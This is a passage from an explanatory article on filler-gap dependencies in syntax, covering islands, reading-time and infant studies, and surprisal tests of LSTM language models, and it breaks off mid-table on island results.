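# Filler-gap dependencies in language models

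## What a filler-gap dependency is

A filler-gap dependency is a relation between a phrase at the front of a clause and a later empty position where listeners interpret that phrase. In "What did the student read?" English speakers take "what" as the object of "read", although nothing follows the verb. Linguists call the phrase the filler and the empty position the gap, which they write as a blank: "What did the student read __?" Relative clauses, clefts and several other sentence types contain the same relation. Syntacticians have studied it since the 1960s, partly because it figures in arguments that children could not learn a language without substantial innate knowledge. Since about 2018, researchers have also used it to test neural networks that learn from text alone. The gap is not marked in the text, and the only sign that one is coming may be a phrase many words earlier.

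### Filler, gap and licensing

"The teacher liked the author" has its object in the ordinary place, after the verb. "Who did the teacher like __?" is a wh-question, a question built around a word such as "who", "what" or "which". "The author, the teacher liked __" is a topicalisation, in which the speaker fronts an ordinary phrase for emphasis or contrast. Take away the filler and both break down: as Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, point out, "Did the teacher like?" and "The teacher liked" are ungrammatical. Fill the gap and they break down again. "Who did the teacher like the editor?" has one person too many, and so has "The author, the teacher liked the editor". (Casual speech does allow "The author, the teacher liked him", with a pronoun where the gap would be, but syntacticians treat that as a different construction.)

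The usual term for this is licensing. To license an element is to make it grammatical, and a filler licenses a gap that would otherwise be an error. A filler without a gap is just as ungrammatical. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018), an early study of the question in neural networks, treats the dependency purely as a licensing relation. This simplification is sensible, but it leaves out meaning, since a network could respond correctly to every missing and surplus object without representing who liked whom.

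How strongly a missing object suggests a gap depends on the verb. "Read" can appear without an object ("The student read all evening"), so "Did the student read?" is grammatical, and a bare "read" is weak evidence of a gap. "Put" requires an object. Borsley and Crysmann (2024), in *Unbounded dependencies*, contrast "What did you put __ on the table?" with the ungrammatical "You put on the table?" and "What did you put it on the table?"

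Objects are the standard case, but the gap can also be a subject, as in "Who do you think __ saw Kim?", or the object of a preposition, as in "Who did Kim talk to __?" With a subject gap directly after "that", "Who do you think that __ saw Kim?" is unacceptable, even though "Who do you think that Kim saw __?", with an object gap, is fine. The subject gap becomes acceptable if an adverb separates it from "that", as in "Who did you say that tomorrow __ would regret his words?"

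Wherever the gap is, the filler normally has the properties that the missing phrase would have had. "Which student do you think __ knows the answer?" has a singular verb after the gap, and "Which students do you think __ know the answer?" has a plural one. So a listener needs to remember properties of the filler, such as whether it is singular or plural, as well as the fact that something is missing.

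One filler normally goes with one gap. "What do you wonder what Kim saw __?" is ungrammatical because it has two fillers but only one gap. Some grammatical sentences are exceptions, with one filler for two gaps, such as "What did Kim cook __ for two hours and eat __ in four minutes?" This also happens with parasitic gaps, which depend on the presence of another gap, as in "Which report did you file __ without reading __?"

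Finally, the distance between a filler and its gap has no fixed limit. Borsley and Crysmann extend their example to "What does she regret that she put __ on the table?" and then to "What did she say she regrets that she put __ on the table?", and it could be extended further. N-gram models, an earlier generation of statistical models, predict each word from a small, fixed number of preceding words. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) note in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* that such models were fundamentally unable to handle structures over long distances. At the gap in the longer sentence, a model that looks back four words has only "regrets that she put", which doesn't show that there is a filler.

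### The family of constructions

Here, a construction is a sentence type with its own form and use. The sentences below follow the templates that Boguraev and colleagues wrote for their experiments, with some endings added. Each construction appears beside a close counterpart that has no gap.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wh-question | Who did the man like __? | Did the man like him? |
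| Embedded wh-question | I know who the man liked __. | I know that the man liked him. |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked __ was kind. | The boy and the man liked him. |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked __. | It was clear that the man liked the boy. |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked __ was the boy. | That the man liked it was clear. |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked __. | Actually, the man liked the boy. |

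A relative clause modifies a noun, as in "the book that Mary liked". A cleft splits one statement into two clauses to single out a phrase, as in "It was the book that Mary liked". A pseudo-cleft also singles out a phrase, but its subject is a wh-clause, as in "What Mary liked was the book". In all of these, the verb "liked" lacks its usual object, and the listener supplies one from earlier in the sentence.

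The word "filler" fits some of these constructions better than others. English can drop the filler from a relative clause, as in "the book you put __ on the table", where only the noun outside the clause identifies the missing object. Clefts are even odder, because the singled-out phrase doesn't always match the gap, as a filler should. In "It's me that __ likes beer", which Borsley and Crysmann discuss, "me" is first person but "likes" is third person. People who run experiments on language models tend to use the term loosely. Boguraev and colleagues, for example, label "the boy" as the filler in their clefts.

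Wh-questions and topicalisation both have a gap but differ in almost every other respect. Sag lists the differences in a set of lecture slides, *Explaining Constructional Diversity*. The filler of a question must contain a wh-word. A topicalised phrase is an ordinary phrase and may even be a verb phrase ("Go to the store, he wouldn't __"), which the filler of a question cannot be. A main-clause question puts the auxiliary verb before the subject ("Who will you visit?"), but topicalisation never does, so "Bagels, do they like" is ungrammatical. A question inside another sentence can have an infinitive ("I wonder who to visit"), but a topicalised clause cannot. Speakers use questions to ask for information, and topicalisation to make a statement about something they want to bring forward or contrast with an alternative.

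They also differ in frequency. Wh-questions are very common, including in speech to children. According to Desai and Nair, topicalisation is extremely rare in natural language and almost absent from adults' speech to children.

This makes the two constructions a demanding test of abstraction. A learner that had stored "who did" and "what did" only as ways to begin a question would get no help from them with "The author, the teacher liked". If knowledge of questions does carry over, the two constructions probably share the filler-gap relation itself, because their words, word order and purpose have so little in common. They could also share something simpler, such as a general readiness to end a sentence straight after the verb, so an experiment needs controls to distinguish these possibilities.

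### Islands

Although there is no limit on the distance between a filler and its gap, speakers reject many gaps that are quite close to their fillers. The classic demonstration is in Ross's 1967 MIT doctoral thesis, *Constraints on Variables in Syntax*. "The hat which I believed that Otto was wearing is red" is grammatical, but "The hat which I believed the claim that Otto was wearing is red" is not. The two added words barely change the sentence's length or meaning, but they place the clause about Otto inside a noun phrase headed by "claim". Ross proposed that nothing may move out of a clause inside a noun phrase with a lexical head noun, meaning an ordinary noun such as "claim" rather than an empty placeholder like "it". He called the regions of a sentence that such constraints seal off "islands".

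Five kinds of island recur in the work on language models. All of the following examples are bad:

- Wh-clause: "What did the student wonder whether the teacher liked __?" (With "think" in place of "wonder whether", the question is fine.)
- Adjunct, an optional modifier such as a time clause: "Who did Robin laugh after Pat called __?"
- Complex noun phrase, a noun with a clause attached: "Which book do you believe the claim that Robin plagiarized __?"
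- Subject: "Who did stories about __ terrify John?"
- Coordination: "Which celebrity did you see Priscilla and __?"

Ross's thesis introduced the general idea and the constraints on complex noun phrases, coordination and clauses that serve as subjects. Others extended the list, and Chaves (2024), in *Island phenomena and related matters*, credits the adjunct cases to Cattell (1976) and Huang (1982). Ross was more lenient about subjects than some of his successors, since he accepted "Of which cars were the hoods damaged by the explosion?"

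The restriction on gaps in coordination does not apply when each half contains a gap for the same filler, as in "Which celebrity did you meet __ at a party and date __ for a few months?" Linguists call this across-the-board extraction.

Linguists dispute how firm the bans are. Ross found that many speakers accept "the money which I have a feeling that the company will squander", which his constraint on complex noun phrases should exclude, and he left the problem open. Chaves collects many more cases, such as "That's the symphony that Schubert died without finishing __" and "How much can you drink __ and still stay sober?" He argues that virtually every island constraint has exceptions, and that the effects come from a mixture of grammar, meaning, context and the effort of processing a complicated sentence. In his view, a gap inside an adjunct is acceptable to the extent that the filler is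 relevant to what the whole sentence asserts, as the symphony is to the statement about Schubert's death but the caller is not to Robin's laughing. Theorists who attribute islands to syntax have to explain such exceptions one by one. In tests of language models, predicting a gap inside an island is therefore not always an error.

### With movement and without it

Noam Chomsky's 1977 paper "On Wh-Movement" is the standard source for the idea that a single operation produces all these constructions. In a movement analysis, "who" starts as the object of "like" and moves to the front of the clause, leaving a gap. Longer dependencies form in short steps. In "Who do you think Kim saw __?", "who" moves first to the front of the clause "Kim saw" and then to the front of the whole sentence.

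The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *On Wh-Movement* lists the properties Chomsky used to identify wh-movement. The movement leaves a gap. It can appear to cross a clause boundary where there is a "bridge", a verb such as "think" that lets a phrase move out of the clause after it. A phrase cannot move out of a complex noun phrase or a wh-clause. Step-by-step movement would explain the wh-clause restriction, because if another wh-phrase already occupies the front of the lower clause, the moving phrase has nowhere to stop on the way.

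These marks also serve as a test for movement. The textbook chapter *Wh- movement* first establishes that questions obey the island constraints, then uses the constraints to argue that relative clauses and topicalisation involve the same movement. Both "Which language did they hire someone who speaks __?" and "This language, they hired someone who speaks __" are unacceptable. The two sentences have different fillers and word orders, so the fact that they fail in the same place suggests a common cause.

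Gerald Gazdar showed in 1981 how to get similar results without movement. He used labels of the form X/Y, which stand for a phrase of type X that lacks a phrase of type Y. The verb "like" normally combines with a noun phrase (NP) to make a verb phrase (VP). In "Who did the teacher like __?", that noun phrase is missing, so "like" on its own counts as VP/NP. Adding "did" and "the teacher" gives S/NP, a sentence that lacks a noun phrase. Attaching the noun phrase "who" at the front cancels the slash and gives a complete S. If there are extra clauses in the middle, each takes the slash from the clause inside it, so the dependency can be any length even though every step is local.

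Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar, the framework Borsley, Crysmann and Chaves use, keeps this idea as a feature named SLASH, whose value is a set that records what is missing. The set is empty again once the filler attaches. "What do you wonder what Kim saw __?" is ungrammatical because the lower "what" has already filled the only gap. Kaplan and Bresnan's Lexical-Functional Grammar of 1982 also does without movement. It represents grammatical functions such as subject and object separately from word order, and the filler and the missing object share one entry in that representation.

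Borsley and Crysmann describe two Irish particles, one that introduces ordinary clauses and another that appears only between a filler and its gap. In the Irish for "the man that I thought would be here", the special particle occurs twice, once in each clause between the filler and the gap. A slash account treats the special particle as part of the form a verb takes when something inside its clause is missing, and a movement account can treat it as a sign that the filler stopped there. On either account, information about the filler is present all the way from the filler to the gap, so it is reasonable to look for the same thing inside a neural network.

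Levine and Sag (2003), in *Some empirical issues in the grammar of extraction*, argue that the two approaches differ in more than notation. They differ, for example, in how they handle sentences with several gaps. If both halves of a coordination must have the same SLASH value, it follows that a single filler can fill both gaps, whereas a theory in which one phrase moves from one position needs something extra to explain this. Experiments on language models are unlikely to settle the question, because a network that tracked missing objects perfectly would be compatible with either account.

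The approaches agree on the point that those experiments can address, which is that one abstract mechanism may underlie constructions that look different. Desai and Nair cite Chomsky, Gazdar, and Kaplan and Bresnan for this view. The theorists still disagree about how much each construction adds. In 1993 Chomsky wrote that constructions survive "only as taxonomic artifacts", the by-products of general principles. Sag instead arranges them in a hierarchy, with a general filler-gap type at the top and questions, relatives and topicalisation beneath it, each adding its own restrictions. A network that transferred some, but not all, of what it learned from one construction to another would easily fit Sag's account. It would not refute Chomsky's, because other principles could explain what did not transfer.

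### Language models and surprisal

A language model is trained to assign probabilities to the next token in a text, given the tokens before it. Tokens can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Most of the models in this line of research are LSTMs or Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent neural network, which reads one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Any information about a filler has to stay in that memory until the model reaches the gap. A Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps a separate representation of each earlier token and can use any of them directly, so the distance between filler and gap is less of an obstacle. Neither design has a built-in representation of fillers or gaps.

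Because the gap itself is silent, researchers look at the token after it. Following "Who did the teacher like", a question mark is consistent with a gap and "him" is not. Following "Did the teacher like", it is the other way round. The standard measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ P(token | preceding text)

With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, because 8 = 2³. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so unexpected tokens have high surprisal and a token with a probability of 1 has none. Psycholinguists also use surprisal to estimate how hard a word is for people to process, although Desai and Nair point to evidence that it does not capture the size of the difficulty in some complex sentences.

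Surprisal is hard to interpret on its own, since a word can be improbable merely because it is rare. Experimenters therefore compare minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the property being tested. For example, "Who did the teacher like?" and "Did the teacher like?" both end with a question mark after the same verb. If the question mark's surprisal is higher without "who", the filler accounts for the difference. This comparison measures only the model's output probabilities, and Desai and Nair caution that these may not directly reflect its internal representations. Two models could assign the same probabilities even if one used a single mechanism for all filler-gap constructions and the other used a separate mechanism for each.

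## How people process gaps, and what animacy does

Psycholinguists, too, have to study gaps through the words around them, usually by measuring how long a reader spends on each word. Many tests of language models are based on sentences that psycholinguists first tried on students.

### Expecting a gap too soon

The basic finding comes from a 1985 chapter by the linguists Stephen Crain and Janet Dean Fodor. They used self-paced reading, in which participants press a button to bring up each new word of a sentence. Participants spent longer on "us" and the words just after it in the question "Who had the little girl expected us to sing those stupid French songs for __?" than in a statement that began "The little girl had expected us to sing". The gap in the question comes after "for", but "expected" can also take an object. Readers apparently interpret "who" as that object at once, then have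 to revise when they reach "us". This slowdown is called the filled-gap effect.

Stowe (1986), in *Parsing WH-constructions*, replicated the effect and asked where else readers expect gaps. Forty-eight students read sentences containing "my brother wanted to know", followed by either "who Ruth will bring us home to __ at Christmas" or "if Ruth will bring us home to Mom at Christmas", where nothing signals a gap. They spent an average of 970 milliseconds on "us" after "who" and 755 after "if". In a third version, "who __ will bring us home to Mom", the gap was the subject and came before "us". Students then spent 801 milliseconds on "us", which was not reliably longer than after "if". Readers who have already found a place for the filler seem to stop looking for gaps, or at least to look less hard.

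The subject "Ruth" caused no reliable slowdown. Stowe offered two explanations. Readers may start searching for a gap only when they see an overt subject and know that the filler still needs a place. Or they may expect a subject gap but find the mistake easy to correct, because they haven't reached a verb yet and so have no interpretation to undo.

Her second experiment put the occupied position inside an island. English allows a gap after "about" in "What did the team laugh about __?", but not when "about" belongs to the subject, as in "Who did the story about __ annoy John?" The table gives the average reading time for "Greg's", the word that shows there is no gap after "about".

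| Sentence, after "The teacher asked" | "Greg's" with "what" | "Greg's" in the matching "if" clause |
|---|---|---|
| what the team laughed about Greg's older brother fumbling | 1,063 ms | 782 ms |
| what the silly story about Greg's older brother was supposed to mean | 800 ms | 798 ms |

Readers slowed sharply where a gap would have been legal but not at all inside the subject. This difference was reliable across readers but fell just short of reliability across the twenty sets of sentences. Inside the subject, readers may have slowed one word earlier, at "about", which took 880 milliseconds after "what" and 750 after "if". Stowe suggested that readers might be blocking a forbidden gap there, but the statistical evidence for this slowdown was weak, and she allowed for other causes.

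### Does the filler make sense here?

In *Plausibility and the Processing of Unbounded Dependencies*, Traxler and Pickering (1996) objected that the filled-gap evidence came from readers pressing a button for every word, which is not normal reading, and from comparing "who" clauses with "if" clauses, which differ in more than the presence of a filler. They instead tracked readers' eye movements, kept the construction constant, and varied whether the filler was a plausible object for the verb.

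One of their sentences began "We like the book that the author wrote unceasingly and with great dedication about __", and another version replaced "book" with "city". Both versions make sense by the end, because an author can write about a book or a city. But authors don't write cities, so readers who try the filler as the object of "wrote" should slow down there in the "city" version and not in the "book" version. As predicted, the 32 readers' first fixation on "wrote unceasingly" lasted longer with "city", averaging 255 milliseconds compared with 222 for "book".

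The island version differed mainly in adding "who", as in "the book that the author who wrote unceasingly and with great dedication saw __". This puts "wrote" inside a relative clause attached to the subject, which cannot contain the gap for "book". The first fixation lasted 223 milliseconds with "city" and 233 with "book", with no reliable difference there or later in the sentence. Judging by their eye movements, readers did not try to place the filler inside the island.

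Traxler and Pickering acknowledged that other evidence was less clear. In 1989 Clifton and Frazier found that people were slower to judge "What did John think the girl who always won received?" than the same question with "excelled" in place of "won". They may have briefly taken "what" as the object of "won", even though "won" is inside an island. But the task measured a judgement at the end of the sentence, and the two verbs may differ in other ways. More recently, Cokal and Sturt's *The real-time status of strong and weak islands* used eye tracking and a variant of the filled-gap method, and again found that readers are sensitive to strong islands (which block every kind of filler) as they read.

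Traxler and Pickering's other experiment tested when readers connect a filler to its verb. In "That's the pistol with which the heartless killer shot the hapless man yesterday afternoon", the gap, if there is one, follows "man". Replacing "pistol" with "garage" makes the sentence absurd. First fixations on "shot" were about 21 milliseconds longer in the absurd sentences, so readers had connected the filler to the verb before they reached the gap. A simple association between "pistol" and "shot" cannot explain the effect, because the experiment also used "in which", which makes the "garage" sentence sensible and the "pistol" sentence absurd. Traxler and Pickering took the result as support for grammars that have no gaps and tie the filler directly to the verb, although they conceded that a reader might instead predict a gap further along. When the filler is an ordinary object, accounts with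 and without gaps make the same prediction, because the gap comes straight after the verb.

### Animacy

Within a fraction of a second, readers evidently use their knowledge of what authors write, and they use animacy in much the same way. Animate nouns, such as "director", refer to living beings, while inanimate nouns, such as "movie", refer to things. The effects of animacy are clearest in relative clauses.

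The noun that a relative clause modifies is its head. In a subject relative, such as "the reporter that attacked the senator", the head is the subject of the verb inside the clause. In an object relative, such as "the reporter that the senator attacked", it is the object. In many experiments, people read object relatives more slowly than subject relatives and make more mistakes about who did what. One common explanation is memory, since after "the reporter that the senator" a reader has to remember two nouns with no verb to attach them to. Another is that the head changes roles, as in "The reporter that the senator attacked admitted the error", where the reporter is the object of "attacked" but the subject of "admitted".

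Animacy has no part in either explanation, but it makes a large difference. Traxler, Morris and Seely (2002), in *Processing Subject and Object Relative Clauses*, tracked readers' eyes over sentences such as these two, which both contain object relatives:

- The director that the movie pleased received a prize.
- The movie that the director watched received a prize.

The sentence about the director was hard. The one about the movie was almost as easy as a subject relative.

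In Dutch, the advantage of subject relatives can disappear. Mak, Vonk and Schriefers (2002), in *The influence of animacy on relative clause processing*, showed from Dutch and German newspapers that animacy strongly affects which kind of relative clause people write, and ran two reading experiments in Dutch. Mak, Vonk and Schriefers (2006), in *Animacy in processing relative clauses*, illustrate the result with "the rock, that the hikers climbed", which took no longer to read than "the hikers, who climbed the rock". Dutch puts the verb last in both clauses, so this comparison avoids the word-order difference that complicates the English comparison. *The Effect of Noun Animacy on the Processing of Unambiguous Sentences* (2011) reports the same pattern in French, using self-paced reading and eye tracking. Subject relatives lost their advantage when the clause had an animate subject and an inanimate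 object.

To explain the effect of animacy, Traxler and colleagues proposed that readers first take the head of any relative clause as its subject, then have to revise when another subject appears. An animate noun makes a good subject, so readers are slower to give up that first analysis. Mak and colleagues (2006) argued that animacy interacts with what the sentence is about. In *The pistol that injured the cowboy*, Lowder and Gordon (2012) attributed the difficulty to joining an inanimate subject to its verb, as in "the movie pleased". They found that this difficulty shrinks when the structure of the sentence separates the two.

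Gennari and MacDonald (2008), in *Semantic indeterminacy in object relative clauses*, attribute the effect to expectations that people learn from ordinary language use. They gave 64 students fragments of Traxler and colleagues' sentences to complete. After an animate head ("The director that ..."), 85% of the completions were subject relatives. After an inanimate one ("The movie that ..."), 65% were object relatives. Nearly everyone completed "The movie that the director" with a verb for something a director does to a movie. Completions of "The director that the movie" varied, including "was written by" and "was about", and very few used a verb like "pleased".

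They then timed 63 other students reading the full sentences, with passives such as "the director that was pleased by the movie" for comparison. The students read object relatives with animate heads more slowly than those with inanimate heads from the second noun onwards, by about 18 milliseconds at that noun and 27 at the start of the main verb. They also answered fewer questions correctly about the relatives with animate heads. Reading slowed where completions had varied widely, which is good evidence that expectation plays a role. This does not rule out the other accounts, and memory may still contribute, because students read even the easier object relatives more slowly than the passives at some points.

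Another weakness of the materials is that exchanging the nouns also changed the verb. "Pleased" and "watched" describe different kinds of event, and verbs like "pleased" were rare in the completions, so some of the apparent effect of animacy may come from unexpected verbs. *The role of animacy in children's interpretation of relative clauses in English* (2020) points out that the easy object relatives are often irreversible. In "the book that the boy is reading", for example, only the boy could be doing the reading, so a person could understand the phrase from the nouns and the verb alone.

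Animacy is not part of the grammatical rule. "The director that the movie pleased" is as grammatical as "the movie that the director watched", and "who" licenses a gap just as "what" does. Animacy guides a reader's guesses about who is doing what to whom, and those guesses affect how likely a gap seems at a given point. If a language model's predictions differ between "who" and "what", the cause could therefore be what it has learned about likely events rather than how it handles the dependency.

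### Infants

Adults start from the filler and look ahead for a gap. Infants may have to work backward from the gap, because they do not yet know which words signal a filler in their language.

In 2003 Seidl, Hollich and Jusczyk showed infants videos in which, for example, a book bumped into a set of keys. The infants then saw the two objects on opposite sides of a screen and heard "What hit the keys?", "What did the book hit?" or "Where are the keys?" An infant who understands the question should look at the object that answers it. The 20-month-olds did so for all three questions and the 13-month-olds for none. The 15-month-olds did so for the subject question ("What hit the keys?") and the "where" question, but not for the object question ("What did the book hit?").

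Gagliardi, Mease and Lidz (2016) suspected that the earlier task was the problem, because the infants had seen only one collision, which left no uncertainty for the question to resolve. In their version, a dog bumped a cat, which then bumped a different dog. The infants saw both dogs while they heard "Which dog did the cat bump?" or "Show me the dog that the cat bumped". The 15-month-olds looked at the correct dog for subject and object questions and for both kinds of relative clause, but only in the second half of the trials. Surprisingly, the 20-month-olds understood the questions but failed on the relative clauses, except when the clause began with "who" instead of "that".

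To explain why older infants did worse, Gagliardi and colleagues suggested that the younger ones were using a shortcut. A 15-month-old who knows that "bump" needs an object can notice that none follows and look for whoever got bumped, without connecting "which dog" to the verb. In this account, the 20-month-olds were attempting the full dependency, but "that" was too weak a signal of a filler for them.

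If so, success at 15 months should depend on knowing verbs. Perkins and Lidz (2019), in *Filler-gap dependency comprehension at 15 months*, tested this using the number of words each infant could say as a proxy for verb knowledge. Only the infants with larger vocabularies succeeded. This fits the shortcut, but the evidence is indirect, because infants who know more words may also be ahead in syntax or process sentences faster.

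A 2021 experiment by the same two researchers, which Perkins, Feldman and Lidz describe in *Mind the Gap*, is harder to pass with a shortcut. It measured how long infants chose to listen to four kinds of sentence:

| | With an object | Without an object |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The cat should bump him! | *The cat should bump! |
| Wh-question | *Which dog should the cat bump him? | Which dog should the cat bump? |

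(An asterisk marks an ungrammatical sentence.) At 18 months, infants listened longer to the grammatical sentence in each row, but at 14 and 15 months they showed no such preference. The preference requires more than noticing a missing object, because a missing object is an error in the statement but correct in the question. The safest estimate of when infants have something like the adult dependency is therefore 18 months, although it rests on a single listening study. The standard test for language models has the same four-way layout.

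Perkins and colleagues also built a statistical learner to test whether a child could discover the dependency by noticing missing objects. The learner recorded which surface features of child-directed English, such as "what" or "did", tend to accompany a verb that lacks an expected object. It used these features to identify most of the sentences with fronted objects, and prior knowledge of which verbs need objects helped considerably.

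### Priming and the lexical boost

People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just heard or read. Psycholinguists call this syntactic priming, and they use it to find out which sentences share a mental representation. If one sentence makes another more likely even though they share few words, the cause is probably their shared structure.

Pickering and Branigan's *The Representation of Verbs* (1998) is a standard demonstration that people tend to repeat sentence structures. Participants completed pairs of written fragments. A first fragment such as "The racing driver showed the torn overall ..." usually leads to an ending like "to the mechanic", while "The racing driver showed the helpful mechanic ..." usually leads to "the torn overall". The second fragment, "The patient showed ...", could take either order, and participants tended to repeat the one they had just used. This happened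 even when the two fragments had different verbs, such as "gave" and "showed", but the tendency was stronger when the verb was the same, an effect called the lexical boost. Changing the verb's tense or number made little difference.

Pickering and Branigan (1998) studied sentences without gaps and concluded that verbs share representations of the structures they occur in, and that each verb also has its own links to them. The shared representations explain priming between different verbs, and recent use of a particular link explains the boost. Researchers who study language models have borrowed both terms, usually to ask whether knowledge of a structure carries over between sentences, and whether it does so better when the sentences share words. The terms describe behaviour, so finding the same pattern in a network does not show that it has the same mechanism as a person.

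### Do people treat the constructions alike?

Islands provide more direct evidence on this. Abeillé and colleagues argued in 2020 that questions, relative clauses and topicalisation do not all fail in the same places, as the case for a single dependency partly assumes. On their account, the subject of a sentence usually belongs to the background of the conversation, while the wh-phrase of a question is its focus, the part that asks for new information. A question with a gap inside its subject makes one phrase partly focus and partly background, and these roles clash. Relative clauses and topicalisation do not put the filler in focus, so neither should show the island effect.

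Cartner, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *Subject islands do not reduce to construction-specific discourse function*, tested this prediction in three studies, one for each construction. In each, 72 English speakers rated sentences on a six-point scale. The test sentence for questions was "Which crime did Stephanie explain the investigator of __ had already questioned the driver?"

A low rating for that sentence would prove little, because it has two other burdens. It contains a long noun phrase, "the investigator of the crime", and it has a filler far from the start of the clause it belongs to. Cartner and colleagues measured each burden separately against the plain statement "Stephanie explained the investigator had already questioned the driver", and subtracted both:

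extra cost = total drop in rating − (drop from the long noun phrase + drop from fronting a whole phrase)

Suppose the long noun phrase lowers the rating by half a point and fronting lowers it by one. A sentence with both should then be rated one and a half points lower, and any drop beyond that is extra. They made the same calculation for gaps inside objects ("Which car did Stephanie explain the investigator had already questioned the driver of __?") and counted an island effect only if the extra drop was larger for subjects than for objects.

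It was greater in all three constructions. The last column of the table compares fronting part of the subject with fronting all of it, in standardised units, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Construction | Gap inside the subject | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wh-question | Which crime did Stephanie explain the investigator of __ had already questioned the driver? | 1.32 (1.02 to 1.61) |
| Relative clause | the crime that Stephanie explained the investigator of __ had already questioned the driver | 1.34 (1.04 to 1.64) |
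| Topicalisation | That crime, Stephanie explained the investigator of __ had already questioned the driver. | 1.15 (0.85 to 1.45) |

The similarity of these figures is the best evidence here that speakers apply one restriction to all three constructions. But in relative clauses and topicalisation, gaps inside subjects and gaps inside objects got about equally low raw ratings, and the island effect appeared only after the subtraction. In topicalisation, even fronting a whole object got low ratings, which may have left little room for ratings to fall further and so made the objects look better than they should. The extra drop in ratings, taken on its own, was also largest for questions and smallest for topicalisation. Cartner and colleagues admit that a weaker version of the discourse account, in which each construction changes the strength of the effect, would predict that order.

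Cartner and colleagues disagree with Abeillé and colleagues partly over how to interpret sentences that leave a preposition behind. Abeillé and colleagues' evidence that relative clauses escape the restriction came from sentences that front the preposition along with the relative pronoun, as in "a sportscar, of which the color delighted the baseball player". When they left the preposition behind, they also found lower ratings for gaps inside subjects in both constructions, which they attributed to processing difficulty. Cartner and colleagues reply that leaving the preposition behind is the normal choice in spoken English and clearly marks the gap's position, so it should not be especially hard to process.

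The researchers do not claim to have refuted the theory, held by Adele Goldberg and others, that any background phrase resists a gap, whichever construction the filler belongs to. If subjects are more in the background than objects in all three constructions, that theory predicts the same results as a syntactic rule, and these studies did not vary how much in the background the subjects were.

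## The four-sentence surprisal test

Stowe's readers slowed down at "us" when an earlier "who" had led them to expect a gap. A language model assigns a probability to every word, so an experimenter can give it the same kind of sentence and measure surprisal instead of reading time. The best-known version of this experiment compares four sentences at a time.

### Networks as experimental subjects

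The idea of treating a network like a participant in a psychology experiment goes back to Jeffrey Elman, whose *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) introduced the simple recurrent network. A year later, Elman reported that these networks had some success predicting the gaps in object relatives. But they learned from toy grammars, and in practice they had trouble with dependencies that spanned many words.

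The approach became more useful once LSTMs could learn from large amounts of real text. In 2016 Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg gave networks openings such as "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether "are" was more probable than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues developed the method in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019), which used controlled sentences to test whether networks track the structure of an unfinished sentence. The method needs only a model's output probabilities, so it works even if nobody understands how the model computes them.

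### Four sentences and one score

Wilcox, Levy, Morita and Futrell designed the test for *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* Each item comes in four versions, with or without a filler and with or without a gap. The surprisals in the last column are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

| Filler | Gap | Sentence | Surprisal of "at" (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
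| No | No | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | 8 bits |
| Yes | No | *I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | 12 bits |
| No | Yes | *I know that the lion devoured __ at sunrise. | 11 bits |
| Yes | Yes | I know what the lion devoured __ at sunrise. | 5 bits |

The verb must require an object, like "devoured" rather than "ate". The clause follows "I know" because a direct question would add "did" and change the form of the verb, so the four sentences would differ in more than the filler and the gap.

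A model that has learned the dependency should find "at" more surprising after "what" if the object is present, and less surprising after "what" if the object is missing. The wh-licensing interaction combines both expectations, with S standing for surprisal:

[S(+filler, −gap) − S(−filler, −gap)] − [S(+filler, +gap) − S(−filler, +gap)]

With the invented numbers, the score is (12 − 8) − (5 − 11) = 4 − (−6) = 10 bits. A score of zero would mean the filler did not affect whether the model expected a gap there.

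Subtracting twice removes effects that have nothing to do with gaps. Suppose every word has 2 bits more surprisal after "what" than after "that", because "what" is rarer in this position. Both sentences with "what" go up by 2 bits, so (14 − 8) − (7 − 11) becomes (16 − 8) − (9 − 11), which is still 10. The same goes for anything that makes "at" less likely after "devoured" than after "gazelle".

To test an island, the experimenter calculates the score twice. "I know what the librarian placed __ on the wrong shelf" has an ordinary gap, and its score might be 10. "I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed __ on the shelf" has its gap inside an adjunct. If the four surprisals for the adjunct version were 8.5 and 8 without a gap and 10.5 and 11 with one (again invented), the score would be (8.5 − 8) − (10.5 − 11) = 1. The model would then barely connect the filler with that position.

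The strictest standard would require the score to fall to zero inside an island. Wilcox and colleagues accepted any statistically reliable drop, because people do not always reject gaps in islands outright, and their expectation of a gap weakens there without always disappearing. This is reasonable, but it means that a network can count as having learned an island while still expecting some gaps in it.

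### What two LSTMs had learned by 2018

Wilcox and colleagues tested two existing LSTMs. Jozefowicz and colleagues had trained the first, the Google model, on a billion words of news text. The second, the Gulordava model, was about a tenth of the size and was trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. The baseline was a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four.

Both LSTMs had clearly positive scores for subject gaps ("who __ showed the presentation to the visitors"), object gaps ("what the businessman showed __ to the visitors") and gaps after a preposition ("who the businessman showed the presentation to __"). The 5-gram model scored exactly zero in all three positions. The LSTMs' scores directly after the gap did not differ reliably between positions. The Google model's score summed over the whole clause was highest for subject gaps, and people similarly find subject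 relatives easier than object relatives.

The distance between the filler and the gap made little difference. The researchers added up to twelve words between them by lengthening the subject, for instance from "your friend" to "your new friend from the south of France". The Google model's scores did not reliably change. The Gulordava model's scores did change reliably when measured just after the gap, but the effect was tiny. Across these experiments, about 86% of the individual scores were positive.

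The networks had also learned that one filler normally goes with one gap. In "I know what __ devoured __ at sunrise", the filler already goes with the subject gap, and both LSTMs had much lower scores at the second gap than at the same gap in the version with a subject.

The results for islands were more mixed:

| Island | Google model | Gulordava model |
|---|---|---|
| Wh-clause ("what Alex said whether your friend devoured __") | Lower score | Lower than in a clause with no introductory word, but not reliably lower than in a "that" clause |
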